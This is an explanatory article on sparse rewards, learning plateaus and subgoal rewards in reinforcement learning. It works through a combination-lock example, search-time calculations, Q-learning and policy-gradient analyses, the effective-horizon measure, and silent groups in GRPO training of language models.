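# Sparse Rewards, Learning Plateaus and the Cost of Subgoal Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

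## What are sparse rewards, plateaus and subgoal rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a numerical reward, and a learning rule then makes the behaviour that preceded high rewards more likely. Unlike in supervised learning, the program isn't given the correct answer for each training example. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to backgammon, Go, video games and robot control, and it is now a routine stage in training large language models.

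In reinforcement learning, the reward both defines the task and provides the only feedback the program learns from. A reward of 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 for anything else defines the goal exactly, but a beginner that loses every game receives only zeros and cannot tell whether it played well or badly in any of them. Designers often add rewards for progress along the way, such as capturing pieces. Learning may then be much faster, but the program now learns to maximise wins plus captured pieces, which is not quite the intended goal.

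### States, actions, returns and values

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state* (such as a board position or a robot's sensor readings), takes an *action*, and receives a reward and a new state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a terminal one. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

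The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones weighted down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. In an example from Murphy's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99 and the final reward is 1. That reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting mildly favors speed. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

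A *value function* is a forecast of the return. One version scores states and the other scores actions within states:

V(s) = average G when the agent starts in s and follows π

Q(s,a) = average G when the agent starts in s, takes a, and then follows π

Murphy illustrates them with a corridor of three squares between two exits, where only the bottom exit gives a reward, of 1. Suppose the agent starts in the middle square and behaves perfectly after its first move. With γ = 1, moving up and moving down both have a Q of 1, because an agent that goes the wrong way can still turn round and reach the bottom exit. These values are correct, but they don't help the agent choose. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up about 0.73, which gives the agent the kind of difference that learners depend on to prefer one action over another.

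Two families of learner recur throughout the literature, and they use reward in different ways. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it nudges the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. A reward first changes the estimate for the action that earned it, and updates on later visits spread the change to earlier states through the maximum. The agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate.

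A *policy-gradient* learner directly adjusts the policy's parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. It samples episodes, estimates the direction in which the expected return J(θ) increases, and takes a small step in that direction: θ ← θ + η∇J(θ). In effect, actions from episodes with high returns become more probable.

### The combination-lock task

One toy problem can illustrate most of the argument. An agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two buttons. One sequence of presses, the same in every episode, opens a lock. A correct press moves the agent to the next choice, and a wrong press ends the episode. Completing the sequence earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent observes how many correct presses it has made so far in the episode, but it initially does not know which button is correct at any step.

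The designer can also place checkpoints after choices 5, 10 and 15, and give the agent a bonus b when it reaches each one. Before discounting, an agent that opens the lock then receives 1 + 3b, and one that fails at choice 12 receives 2b instead of nothing.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the version of this task without checkpoints as a classical example. The agent moves along a chain of states, where a good action advances it, a bad one ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Harder variants are still used to test exploration. In the one that *ReversedQ* (2026) describes, the first action sends the agent to one of two locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1.0. At each step, only one action makes progress, and the correct action changes over time. Every other action leads to a "sink" state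 that the agent cannot leave. The agent can fail by finding neither reward or by settling for the smaller one.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The *task reward* is the reward for doing what the designer wants, before anyone adds anything to help learning. In the lock example, it is the reward of 1 for the full sequence. A task reward is *sparse* when it is zero almost everywhere, and *dense* when it provides feedback at many or all steps.

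*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measures sparsity by reward density. It represents a task as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows, and defines reward density as the share of arrows that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. A task has sparse rewards if its density is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no exact threshold, so it ranks tasks by sparsity rather than classifying them as sparse or not. The lock has 20 choices with two buttons each, which makes 40 arrows. Only one gives a reward, so the density is 1/40, or 0.025. With checkpoints, four arrows give a reward, and the density rises to 0.1.

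Two tasks can have nearly the same density and differ in how easily random actions solve them. Molinghen and Lenaerts showed this with a map of 101 transitions, three of them rewarded. They removed up to four unrewarded transitions, one after another, which raised the density slightly. Then they let an agent move at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of at most 12, 13 or 14 steps. The agent reached the exit less often as the density rose, because the removed transitions had been useful shortcuts. The densities ranged only from about 0.030 to 0.031, so the experiment does not show that density is generally uninformative. Density also understates how much harder the lock becomes as it gets longer. Doubling its length halves the density, but the time needed to open it by random pressing grows exponentially with length.

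The placement of the rewards seems to matter more. Molinghen and Lenaerts define a *bottleneck* as a smallest set of transitions that every route from start to goal must pass through, and say it has "zero-incentive dynamics" when none of those transitions gives a reward. In the lock, each of the 20 right presses is a bottleneck by itself, and the first 19 have zero-incentive dynamics. To test whether placement matters, they trained a team of agents in a grid world where members must block laser beams so that others can cross. In a modified version, the team received an extra reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. Reward density was the same in every condition. Across 30 random seeds, the team learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

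With the checkpoints, a reward follows every press within four steps, whereas without them the first reward comes 19 steps after the first press.

Late rewards and rare rewards are separate problems, though the word "sparse" covers both. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of why sparse rewards work so well in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model trains on scores that stand in for people's preferences. Such a score arrives only once, at the end of a response, so it is sparse within the episode. But every response receives one, and responses of different quality receive different scores. A learner can work with that. The lock is sparse in the harsher sense that nearly all episodes return exactly the same number. (For language models, the usual terms are *outcome reward* for a reward on the final result only and *process reward* for one on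 individual steps or turns.)

Dense rewards do not guarantee easy learning either. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares two reward functions that both assign a value to every state. The first was optimised for fast learning. The second had an "action gap" near zero, meaning that the best action in a state was worth barely more than the next best, and Q-learning did much worse with it. The optimised function's intermediate rewards are all negative, so that the agent does not find them more attractive than the goal.

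### Subgoal rewards and reward shaping

A *subgoal reward*, or bonus, is an extra reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the goal, such as a checkpoint. *Reward shaping* is the wider term for adding any extra reward F to the task reward r to speed up learning, so that the agent trains on r + F. F doesn't have to depend on reaching an intermediate state. For example, *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a shaping reward of −0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal, which changes a little with every step the agent takes.

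Researchers usually add subgoal rewards to help the agent explore. *Exploration via Sample-Efficient Subgoal Design* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) describes subgoals with an added reward as supplemental feedback that steers the agent towards useful parts of the state space when the task's own rewards are sparse and delayed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) uses an extreme form of this idea in a dense version of a combination lock, where the agent earns reward for as long as it stays in the good states, which amounts to a checkpoint after every choice.

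It matters a great deal whether a subgoal reward is *one-time* or *repeatable*. The agent receives a one-time reward at most once per episode, and a repeatable one every time it reaches the subgoal. Some environments have subgoals that the agent can visit only once per episode. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) call these subgoals "one-way" and note that many practical systems rely heavily on rewarding arrival at them. The lock's checkpoints are one-way because the agent can't go back. In other tasks, the designer has to enforce the limit. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* gives a reward of 1 for picking up a resource and a penalty of 100 for dropping it, so an agent that drops the resource and picks it up again loses far more than it gains.

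Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a bonus each time it touches the ball, and so may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. He also describes the best-known safeguard, *potential-based shaping*, which adds a reward of the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses that reward when it moves back.

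### Two senses of "plateau"

People say a training run has hit a plateau when its average return stops rising. They also use the word for two different possible causes of the flat curve.

One kind of plateau is a region of *states*. In a large empty room with a distant exit and no reward on the floor, every step in any direction earns zero, so the agent's value estimates all tie and it wanders. The true values can still differ. In the lock, with γ = 0.99, a correct first press is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, to an agent that plays perfectly afterwards, while a wrong press is worth nothing. The agent can't learn these values until it has received some reward, so the plateau is in its experience.

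The other is a region of *policies* where the expected return J(θ) hardly changes as the parameters change. Suppose an agent makes the right press with probability p at each of the lock's 20 choices. Without discounting, its expected return is p²⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 is a real improvement in behaviour, but it only raises the expected return from about one in a million to less than four in a hundred thousand. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases the return from 0.12 to 1. The expected return is nearly flat until p gets close to 1, and an untrained agent starts in the flat region.

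The second sense is older than reinforcement learning in its present form. Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, considered a machine that improves by hill-climbing. It repeatedly varies its parameters a little and keeps the changes that raise a success score. Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all was a more basic obstacle than the usual worry, getting stuck on a minor one. He described a "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. Small steps then produce "much aimless wandering without compensating information gains", and taking steps large enough to be useful is no longer hill-climbing. He suggested changing which trial solutions count as neighbours, so that small steps can lead to improvement. A subgoal reward keeps the same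 neighbours but changes the score so that partial progress raises it.

The two kinds of plateau often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the empty room is small and its door is wide, a random walk gets out often enough that better policies have a clearly higher average return, even though no step inside the room earns a reward. If every checkpoint in the lock gives a reward but the agent has learned to press the wrong button first almost every time, rewards differ along the chain, yet the expected return is still nearly flat with respect to choices 2 to 20 because the agent hardly ever gets to make them. A bonus can therefore remove the plateau in the rewards without removing the one in the expected return.

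### What do the checkpoints buy, and what do they cost?

Subgoal rewards help the agent learn to open the lock because an agent pressing at random will find five correct presses in a row far sooner than twenty. Once it has learned the first five reliably, the next checkpoint is again only five presses away.

The drawback of subgoal rewards is harder to see, partly because it doesn't arise in the lock as defined. The checkpoints lie on the only path to the goal and each gives its bonus once, so for any positive b the policy that collects the most bonus also opens the lock. If the agent could step back from choice 6 to choice 5 and collect the checkpoint's bonus again, it might earn more reward by circling there than by finishing.

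Even in the forgiving version, the designer has to know in advance that a correct fifth press is progress and how to detect it. This is trivial for the lock, but in other problems it may be most of the designer's work. Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that even potential-based shaping, despite its guarantees, depends on knowledge of the particular problem that the designer may not have.

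## How long does it take to find a rare reward by chance?

An agent whose only reward lies at the end of a task must reach the end once by chance before its learning rule has any reward to learn from. How long this takes depends on the length of the task and, often more, on how far a wrong move sets the agent back.

### A lock and a corridor

An agent that presses buttons at random gets each of the lock's 20 choices right with probability 1/2, so it opens the lock in a given episode with probability 2⁻²⁰. On average it needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes for its first success. Half of all such agents succeed within about 727,000 episodes, but more than a third still have not succeeded after 1,048,576. Half of the episodes end at the first press, and the average length is almost exactly two presses, so the first success takes about 2.1 million presses on average.

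With two buttons, each additional choice doubles the average number of episodes needed to find the reward. A lock with 10 choices takes 1,024 episodes on average, and one with 30 takes over a billion. With A buttons and T choices, the average is Aᵀ episodes, so adding a third button at each of 20 choices raises it from about a million to about 3.5 billion.

In a corridor of 21 squares, an agent starts at one end and the exit is at the other. The agent can step forward or back, and a step back from the first square leaves it where it is. Only the step into the exit earns a reward. Like the lock, the corridor has 20 correct moves between the start and the reward, two actions at each point, and a reward density of 0.025, or one transition in 40. But a random agent reaches the exit after 420 steps on average.

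The calculation is short. Let h(k) be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from square k to square k + 1, counting from 0. On square 0 it moves on half the time, so h(0) = 2. On any later square, it either moves on or drops back one square and has to make up the lost ground:

h(k) = 1 + ½ [h(k−1) + h(k)], which gives h(k) = h(k−1) + 2

The 20 squares therefore take 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 40 = 420 steps. For a corridor of N moves the total is N(N + 1), which grows with the square of the length.

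The difference is in the price of a mistake. In the corridor a wrong step costs one square, while in the lock a wrong press costs all the progress so far. There is a good deal of room between these two cases. If the agent is slightly more likely to step back than forward, 55% against 45%, the corridor becomes exponential too, though with a smaller base than the lock:

| Correct moves needed | Corridor, even odds | Corridor, 55% backward | Lock (total presses) |
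|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | about 250 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | about 2,800 | about 2.1 million |
| 40 | 1,640 | about 168,000 | about 2.2 trillion |

### Q-learning before the first reward

So far the agent has pressed buttons at random by assumption. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero behaves the same way until its first success, because every update before then leaves the estimates at zero and the actions tied.

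Whitehead (1991) turned this observation into a theorem. He considered tasks in which only entering the goal earns a reward, every action can be undone, and the mix of helpful and harmful actions is the same in every state except at the outer edge. In such a task, the time a zero-initialised Q-learner needs for its first success is exactly that of a random walk along a line. What matters most is P₊, the probability that an action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance at all. If P₊ is above 1/2, the expected search time is exponential in the depth of the state space, meaning the greatest distance from the goal that any state has. If P₊ is exactly 1/2 and the starting distance stays fixed, the time grows only linearly with depth. (The even corridor above grows quadratically because lengthening it moves the start further away as well.)

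Whitehead thought that P₊ above 1/2 was the normal case for interesting problems. In his example, a robot that builds an engine by fitting parts together at random is far more likely to do something useless or harmful than helpful, because the parts have to go on in a certain order. In his plots for an agent that starts 10 steps from the goal, search time rises steeply with depth even at P₊ = 0.51.

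He concluded that trial and error alone scales badly and that learners need help, for instance from a critic who marks individual actions as good or bad. He proved that with such a critic, even one who comments only occasionally, the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states if the depth and number of actions are fixed.

### Why a penalty of −1 per step helps

Two years later, Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the learner could do without the critic. A simple change to how the designer represents the task, or to the learner's initial values, was enough to make the search tractable. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe the version with a changed reward. Every action earns −1, all estimates start at zero, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.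 Since the outcomes of actions are deterministic, the step size η can be 1, and the update becomes

Q(s,a) ← −1 + γ max Q(s′,a′)

With γ = 1, −Q(s,a) approximates the number of steps to the goal if the agent starts with action a. An initial value of 0 is therefore optimistic, since it puts the goal zero steps away. Trying an action lowers its value, so the agent turns to an action it has not tried yet. The reward pushes the agent outward by making the places it has visited look worse than the places it hasn't, even though the reward contains no information about where the goal is.

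Suppose the agent in the corridor breaks every tie in the wrong direction. When it first arrives on square 5, stepping forward and stepping back both have an estimate of 0, and it steps back to square 4. The best estimate there is −1, for going forward, so the estimate for stepping back from square 5 drops to −2. The agent then returns to square 5 and steps forward, because that untried step still has an estimate of 0. Each new square takes three steps. Even in this worst case, and with some extra steps near the wall, the agent reaches the exit in 60 steps, compared with an average of 420 for the random walk.

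The gain can be much larger than sevenfold. Koenig and Simmons prove that Q-learning with the penalty needs at most on the order of n³ steps to reach a goal in a state space with n states. They also show that no algorithm that starts without knowledge of the state space can improve on that order in the worst case. Their example is a chain in which each state has one action that leads to the next state and one that leads back to each earlier state. If it breaks ties unluckily, any such algorithm needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps on this chain, or 1,540 for 21 states. A random walk on the 21-state chain would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps on average.

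An agent that also keeps a map of what it has explored can do better in some state spaces. In one constructed family, Q-learning can need on the order of n³ steps, but a map-keeping variant needs only on the order of n². The map doesn't help in the hard chain, because an agent can only plan through the part it already knows.

These guarantees assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. The lock violates this assumption because a wrong press ends the episode. With a penalty of −1 per press added to the reward of 1 for opening the lock, the full sequence returns −20 + 1 = −19 without discounting, and a wrong first press returns −1. Failing immediately is now the best policy, and a Q-learner will soon settle on it. If a wrong press sent the agent back to the first choice instead of ending the episode, the n³ guarantee would apply.

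The other change, raising the initial values, avoids this problem. Koenig and Simmons (1996) list it as an alternative to the penalty in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. Suppose every estimate in the original lock starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1. A wrong press ends the episode without a reward, so its estimate falls to 0, while the estimate for the right press at that point stays well above 0, so the agent never repeats a mistake. Each failed episode rules out one wrong button, so the agent opens the lock by episode 21.

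Random search takes about a million episodes on average to open the lock, but a learner that remembers what it has tried can need far fewer, because the lock reveals each mistake as it happens. If the lock accepted all 20 presses before responding, like a password prompt, nothing in an episode would show which press had been wrong. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that in the worst case of this kind, any algorithm has to try about half of the Aᵀ possible sequences to have an even chance of finding the rewarded one. For 20 binary choices, this is about 524,000 episodes, compared with 727,000 for a random agent, so searching methodically saves little when failures contain no information.

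### The effective horizon

Most practical systems use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Two standard algorithms, DQN (a form of Q-learning) and PPO (a policy-gradient method), explore largely at random. Theorists favour more systematic methods, such as exploration bonuses based on uncertainty. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) says that DQN and PPO don't use these bonuses partly because the bonuses' guarantees hold only where simple functions can represent the values and policies. Random exploration has an exponential worst case, but DQN and PPO often succeed with it.

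Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property that separates the tasks these algorithms solve from the ones they don't. They started from a deliberately crude algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"). To choose the first action, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions m times, acting at random after each sequence until the episode ends. It then averages the returns for each sequence and fixes the first action of the one with the highest average. It chooses each later action in the same way.

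For T choices with A actions each, GORP takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. The authors write this as T² times A to the power H, with

H = k + logₐ m (a logarithm to base A)

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which GORP has at least an even chance of returning the best policy. It combines how far ahead the agent must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it must sample to tell which option is better. The number of environment steps GORP needs is exponential only in H, rather than in T as in the ordinary worst case.

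In the lock, H is about as large as T. A correct first press followed by random ones succeeds once in 524,288 attempts, and a wrong first press never does. The correct press is better on average, but the agent needs an enormous number of samples to detect this. If the lock instead gave a reward of 1 for each correct press, a correct first press would earn about 2 on average, counting the lucky presses that follow it, and a wrong one would earn 0. A few random episodes would reveal the difference, so H would be small. Giving the same total reward at the end of the episode would leave these averages unchanged, so H would stay small. By this measure too, late rewards are a much smaller problem than rare ones.

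To test the measure on realistic tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They enumerated every state of every task, which let them compute H and several older difficulty measures. Then they trained PPO and DQN on each task for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN in 117.

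Unexpectedly, in 104 of the tasks, an agent could behave optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it acted at random afterwards. PPO solved 80 of these tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. The lock has this property too, so the property alone doesn't make a task easy. The number of samples also matters, which is why H includes it.

Among the tasks that PPO solved, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the prediction from the effective horizon, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.15. The effective-horizon prediction was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, while the worst-case formula was typically off by a factor of more than ten billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, the worst case is about 10²⁵ training steps. The bound of 10.2 on the effective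 horizon implies roughly 180 million, and both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The effective horizon is also good at predicting which tasks get solved at all, but these results are less striking. With the best cutoff, it classified 86% of tasks correctly for both PPO and DQN. Always guessing "solved" would be right for 61% of tasks with PPO and 75% with DQN. For DQN, two of the older measures reached 85%.

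The results for extra rewards, which matter most here, are weaker still. The paper compares the change in training steps predicted by the effective horizon with the actual change on 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with potential-based shaping. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but twice the correlation for DQN (0.70). The paper describes the effective horizon as accurately capturing the effect of shaping, which seems too strong.

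Computing H requires a complete table of the task's states, and anyone who has that table can usually calculate the best policy directly. H also applies only to deterministic tasks and does not account for generalisation, a neural network's ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a task was easy or hard than for predicting how hard a new one will be.

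### Subgoals that earn nothing

Reward density is the same in the lock and the corridor, but a random agent needs about 5,000 times as many moves to open the lock, which is further evidence that density is a poor measure of difficulty. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) calls a task sparse when an agent that picks every action with equal probability has almost no chance of seeing a reward. This definition fits these cases better. Usually the reward is far from the start, but it can also be close by and available for only a few time steps.

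In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the original DQN never scored above zero during 50 million frames of training. By 2023 the best general-purpose learners had reached about 11,000 points, roughly enough to finish the first level, but the human record was 1.3 million.

Games like this are hard partly because the player must take several unrewarded steps before reaching a rewarded one. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested whether learning algorithms can find such steps for themselves. They used the laser gridworld from their work on reward placement, discussed earlier, on a map with four agents and three beams. An agent can block only beams of its own colour, and it dies if it walks into any other. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, while a death gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Crossing a beam gives no reward, but the team can't finish without doing it.

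They trained five algorithms for four million steps each, with 16 random seeds. Three (VDN, QMIX and QPLEX) are general methods for teams of agents. The other two, MASER and HAVEN, search for subgoals automatically and had outperformed general methods in a StarCraft benchmark. Neither did better than VDN here, and no algorithm learned to complete the task. When the researchers rewarded first crossings, as in their experiment on delays, all five got every agent to the exit.

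The authors suspect that the two subgoal methods fail because they rely on reward to recognise a subgoal. MASER picks out states with a high expected return, and HAVEN sets subgoals with a higher-level policy that itself learns from reward. If a necessary step has never led to a reward, neither method has a way to recognise it as valuable. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% within the first 50,000 steps, a little over 1% of training, so the agents might have found the exit more often if it had fallen more slowly. The comparison does show that rewarding the crossings was enough when the rest of the setup was the same.

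An algorithm can also find subgoals without any reward, by looking at how the task's states connect. Molinghen and Lenaerts recorded random movement, built a graph of the visited states and searched it for narrow bridges between well-connected regions. With one agent on a simple map, the method clearly identified the doorway. The signal was weaker with two agents and disappeared with three, and the computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents.

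Catacora Ocana and colleagues list nine features that affect learning when rewards are rare. One is unrewarded subtasks of this kind, which they call "partially ordered subtasks". In their example, which Molinghen and Lenaerts recount, an agent has to learn both to swim and to climb before it earns any reward. A novelty bonus may lead it to learn swimming first, but it can forget how to swim while it practises climbing. The overview gives this as a theoretical argument, without an experiment.

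The lock and the corridor differ in two other features on the list: whether the agent can return to an earlier state, and whether some states end the episode early. Another feature is whether the designer can choose where each episode starts. If so, the designer can begin training next to the goal and gradually move the starting point back, so that the agent never faces the full search. This technique also requires that the task be reversible and that the designer already know where the goal is.

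The remaining features are the need to backtrack, irrelevant moving objects, random outcomes, different actions that have the same effect, and layouts that change between episodes. These features matter because a method can handle rare rewards well in one task and badly in another. Random network distillation (RND), which pays the agent a bonus for unfamiliar observations, was the first method trained from start to finish by reinforcement learning to reach 11,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that it performs poorly in worlds with distracting objects and in worlds that require backtracking.

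## Why does a learner with no successes get no direction?

A Q-learner that has never found a reward has nothing to copy back to earlier states. Similarly, when success is rare, a policy-gradient learner's estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters θ, is usually exactly zero.

### The gradient shrinks with the success rate

Suppose an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting. The expected return J(θ) is then the probability of success, p, which is the sum of the probabilities P(τ) of all successful episodes τ. The gradient of a positive quantity equals the quantity times the gradient of its logarithm, so

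∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) = p × (average of ∇log P(τ) over successful episodes)

The term ∇log P(τ) is the episode's *score*, the direction in θ that makes that episode more likely. It equals the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the agent's choices. Failed episodes have zero reward, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The average score of the successful episodes is usually moderate in size, so the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to p.

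Suppose the agent in the lock has one parameter θᵢ for each choice and presses the right button with probability qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)), the logistic function. The derivative of log qᵢ with respect to θᵢ is 1 − qᵢ, which is 1/2 for an untrained agent. Each of the gradient's 20 components is therefore the chance of success, 2⁻²⁰, times 1/2, which is 2⁻²¹, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

When all 20 choices have the same probability q, each component of the gradient is q²⁰(1 − q). An agent that follows this exact gradient with a step size of 1 stays below a 1% success rate for about 237,000 steps, then goes from 1% to 90% in about 450. The update rule stays the same throughout and only the size of the gradient changes, even though the curve looks like a sudden discovery.

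A tiny gradient is a serious problem for real learners because they have to estimate it from episodes. An agent that knew the exact gradient could take bigger steps, because the 20 components are equal and the gradient points straight at the solution however small it is.

### How many episodes an estimate needs

The standard estimate averages reward times score over n episodes. In the untrained lock, a single episode contributes 1/2 to each component with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean is p/2 and the standard deviation is ½√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over n episodes divides the standard deviation by √n, so

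signal-to-noise ratio = √(np/(1 − p)) ≈ √(np)

The ratio reaches 1 at about n = 1/p, which for the lock is a million episodes, the same as the average search time. With 1,000 episodes it is about 0.03. Roughly 999 out of 1,000 such batches contain no success and leave the agent's policy unchanged. The remaining batch contains one success and gives an estimate about 1,000 times too large, which makes the estimates correct on average.

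Changing the reward to −1 for failure and 0 for success makes the gradient harder to estimate. The expected return shifts by a constant, so the true gradient stays the same, but failed episodes now contribute to the estimate. Each one pushes the agent away from whatever it just did, including its correct presses, and these pushes cancel only on average. For the first choice, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about p√n, so a usable estimate takes around a trillion episodes. Penalties helped the Q-learner in the corridor, but a policy-gradient learner, unlike the Q-learner, keeps no record of which actions it has tried.

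### What theory proves about flat regions

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that the gradient can shrink exponentially as the task gets longer. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each and a discount factor of H/(H + 1). If the policy gives the useful action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), even though the policy's return is far below the best possible. The constants are loose, and the bound applies to the gradient only when the chain has several hundred states. At H = 600, the bound is about 10⁻⁷².

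The same bound holds for many higher derivatives, so the curvature of the objective is almost zero too. Optimisation methods that use curvature to escape flat spots therefore gain little from it here. A small gradient also doesn't show whether learning has finished or has yet to begin. An untrained agent in the lock has the same gradient as one that presses the wrong button once in two million presses.

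Agarwal and colleagues point out that the result applies to methods that look for a policy with a small gradient, and that other algorithms solve the chain in a polynomial number of steps. Likewise, an optimistic Q-learner opens the lock by episode 21. They also prove that gradient ascent converges in polynomial time if training episodes start from a wide enough spread of states. In the lock, for instance, an episode that starts at the last choice succeeds half the time.

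### Plateaus that sparse rewards do not cause

For a table policy in the usual softmax form, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter, the gradient for action a in state s is proportional to

d(s) × π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − V(s)]

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in s, and the bracketed term is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the policy's average. Sparse rewards make the advantages tiny. Even when an advantage is large, the gradient can vanish if the agent rarely visits the state or rarely takes the action.

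*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) gives an example in which rarely visiting a state slows learning. An agent can stay in its current state or switch between two states, i and j. Staying in i earns a reward, but the best policy involves j. At first the agent spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Because the gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, the agent learns to stay in i faster than it learns to stay in j, so it visits j even less. In the simulation, the share of time in j falls to 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stays on an extremely flat plateau before the agent finds the best policy.

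The paper's remedy, the *natural gradient*, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. For a table policy, this removes the weighting by visits, and with exact gradients the agent reaches the best policy about ten million times sooner. But if an agent has only sampled episodes and none succeeded, its gradient estimate is zero and stays zero after rescaling.

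Rarely chosen actions cause a plateau even when every episode earns a reward. Suppose an agent chooses once between a button worth 1 and a button worth 0.5. The gradient is 0.5q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing the better button. This is 0.125 when both buttons are equally likely, but only about 0.0005 when the agent almost always chooses the worse one (q = 0.001). A common precaution is to add a term to the objective that keeps probabilities away from zero. With one such term, a "log barrier", Agarwal and colleagues proved convergence in polynomial time, again when starting states are well spread. Without it, they could prove only that the agent eventually converges, and they conjecture that this can take exponentially long.

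Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, describe a third cause: parts of a task that compete for the same parameters. In their smallest example, the agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions, and each context has its own correct action. The policy has a parameter for each context and a shared one that favours the same action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two contexts, then under the exact gradient J₂ changes at the rate

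2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

With J₁ at 0.5 and J₂ at 0.1, this is negative, so the agent gets worse in the second context while it improves in the first. Once it has mastered the first, it starts on the second from a very low success rate, where the gradient is tiny. Among runs that began with a low success rate, 20% passed through a plateau where progress slowed to 10⁻⁵ or less. With eight contexts, the agent learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

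The plateaus disappeared when the researchers trained the same policy by supervised learning on the correct actions, even though the shared parameter still caused interference. Supervised learning raises log p instead of p. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, which lacks the factor of p that flattens the reinforcement-learning objective. In the lock, a learner that sees the right sequence gets a gradient of 1/2 for each choice from the start.

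Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that interference may explain plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to collect pellets and both avoid and eat ghosts. They also note that many complex tasks show no visible plateaus.

### Silent groups in language-model training

Language models now often train on *verifiable rewards*, where an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem G times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

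If all the answers fail, each one equals the average and the group contributes no gradient from reward. The same happens if all succeed. When each answer is right with probability p, the chance of such a *silent group* is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate | Silent, G = 8 | Silent, G = 16 | Silent, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
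| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |

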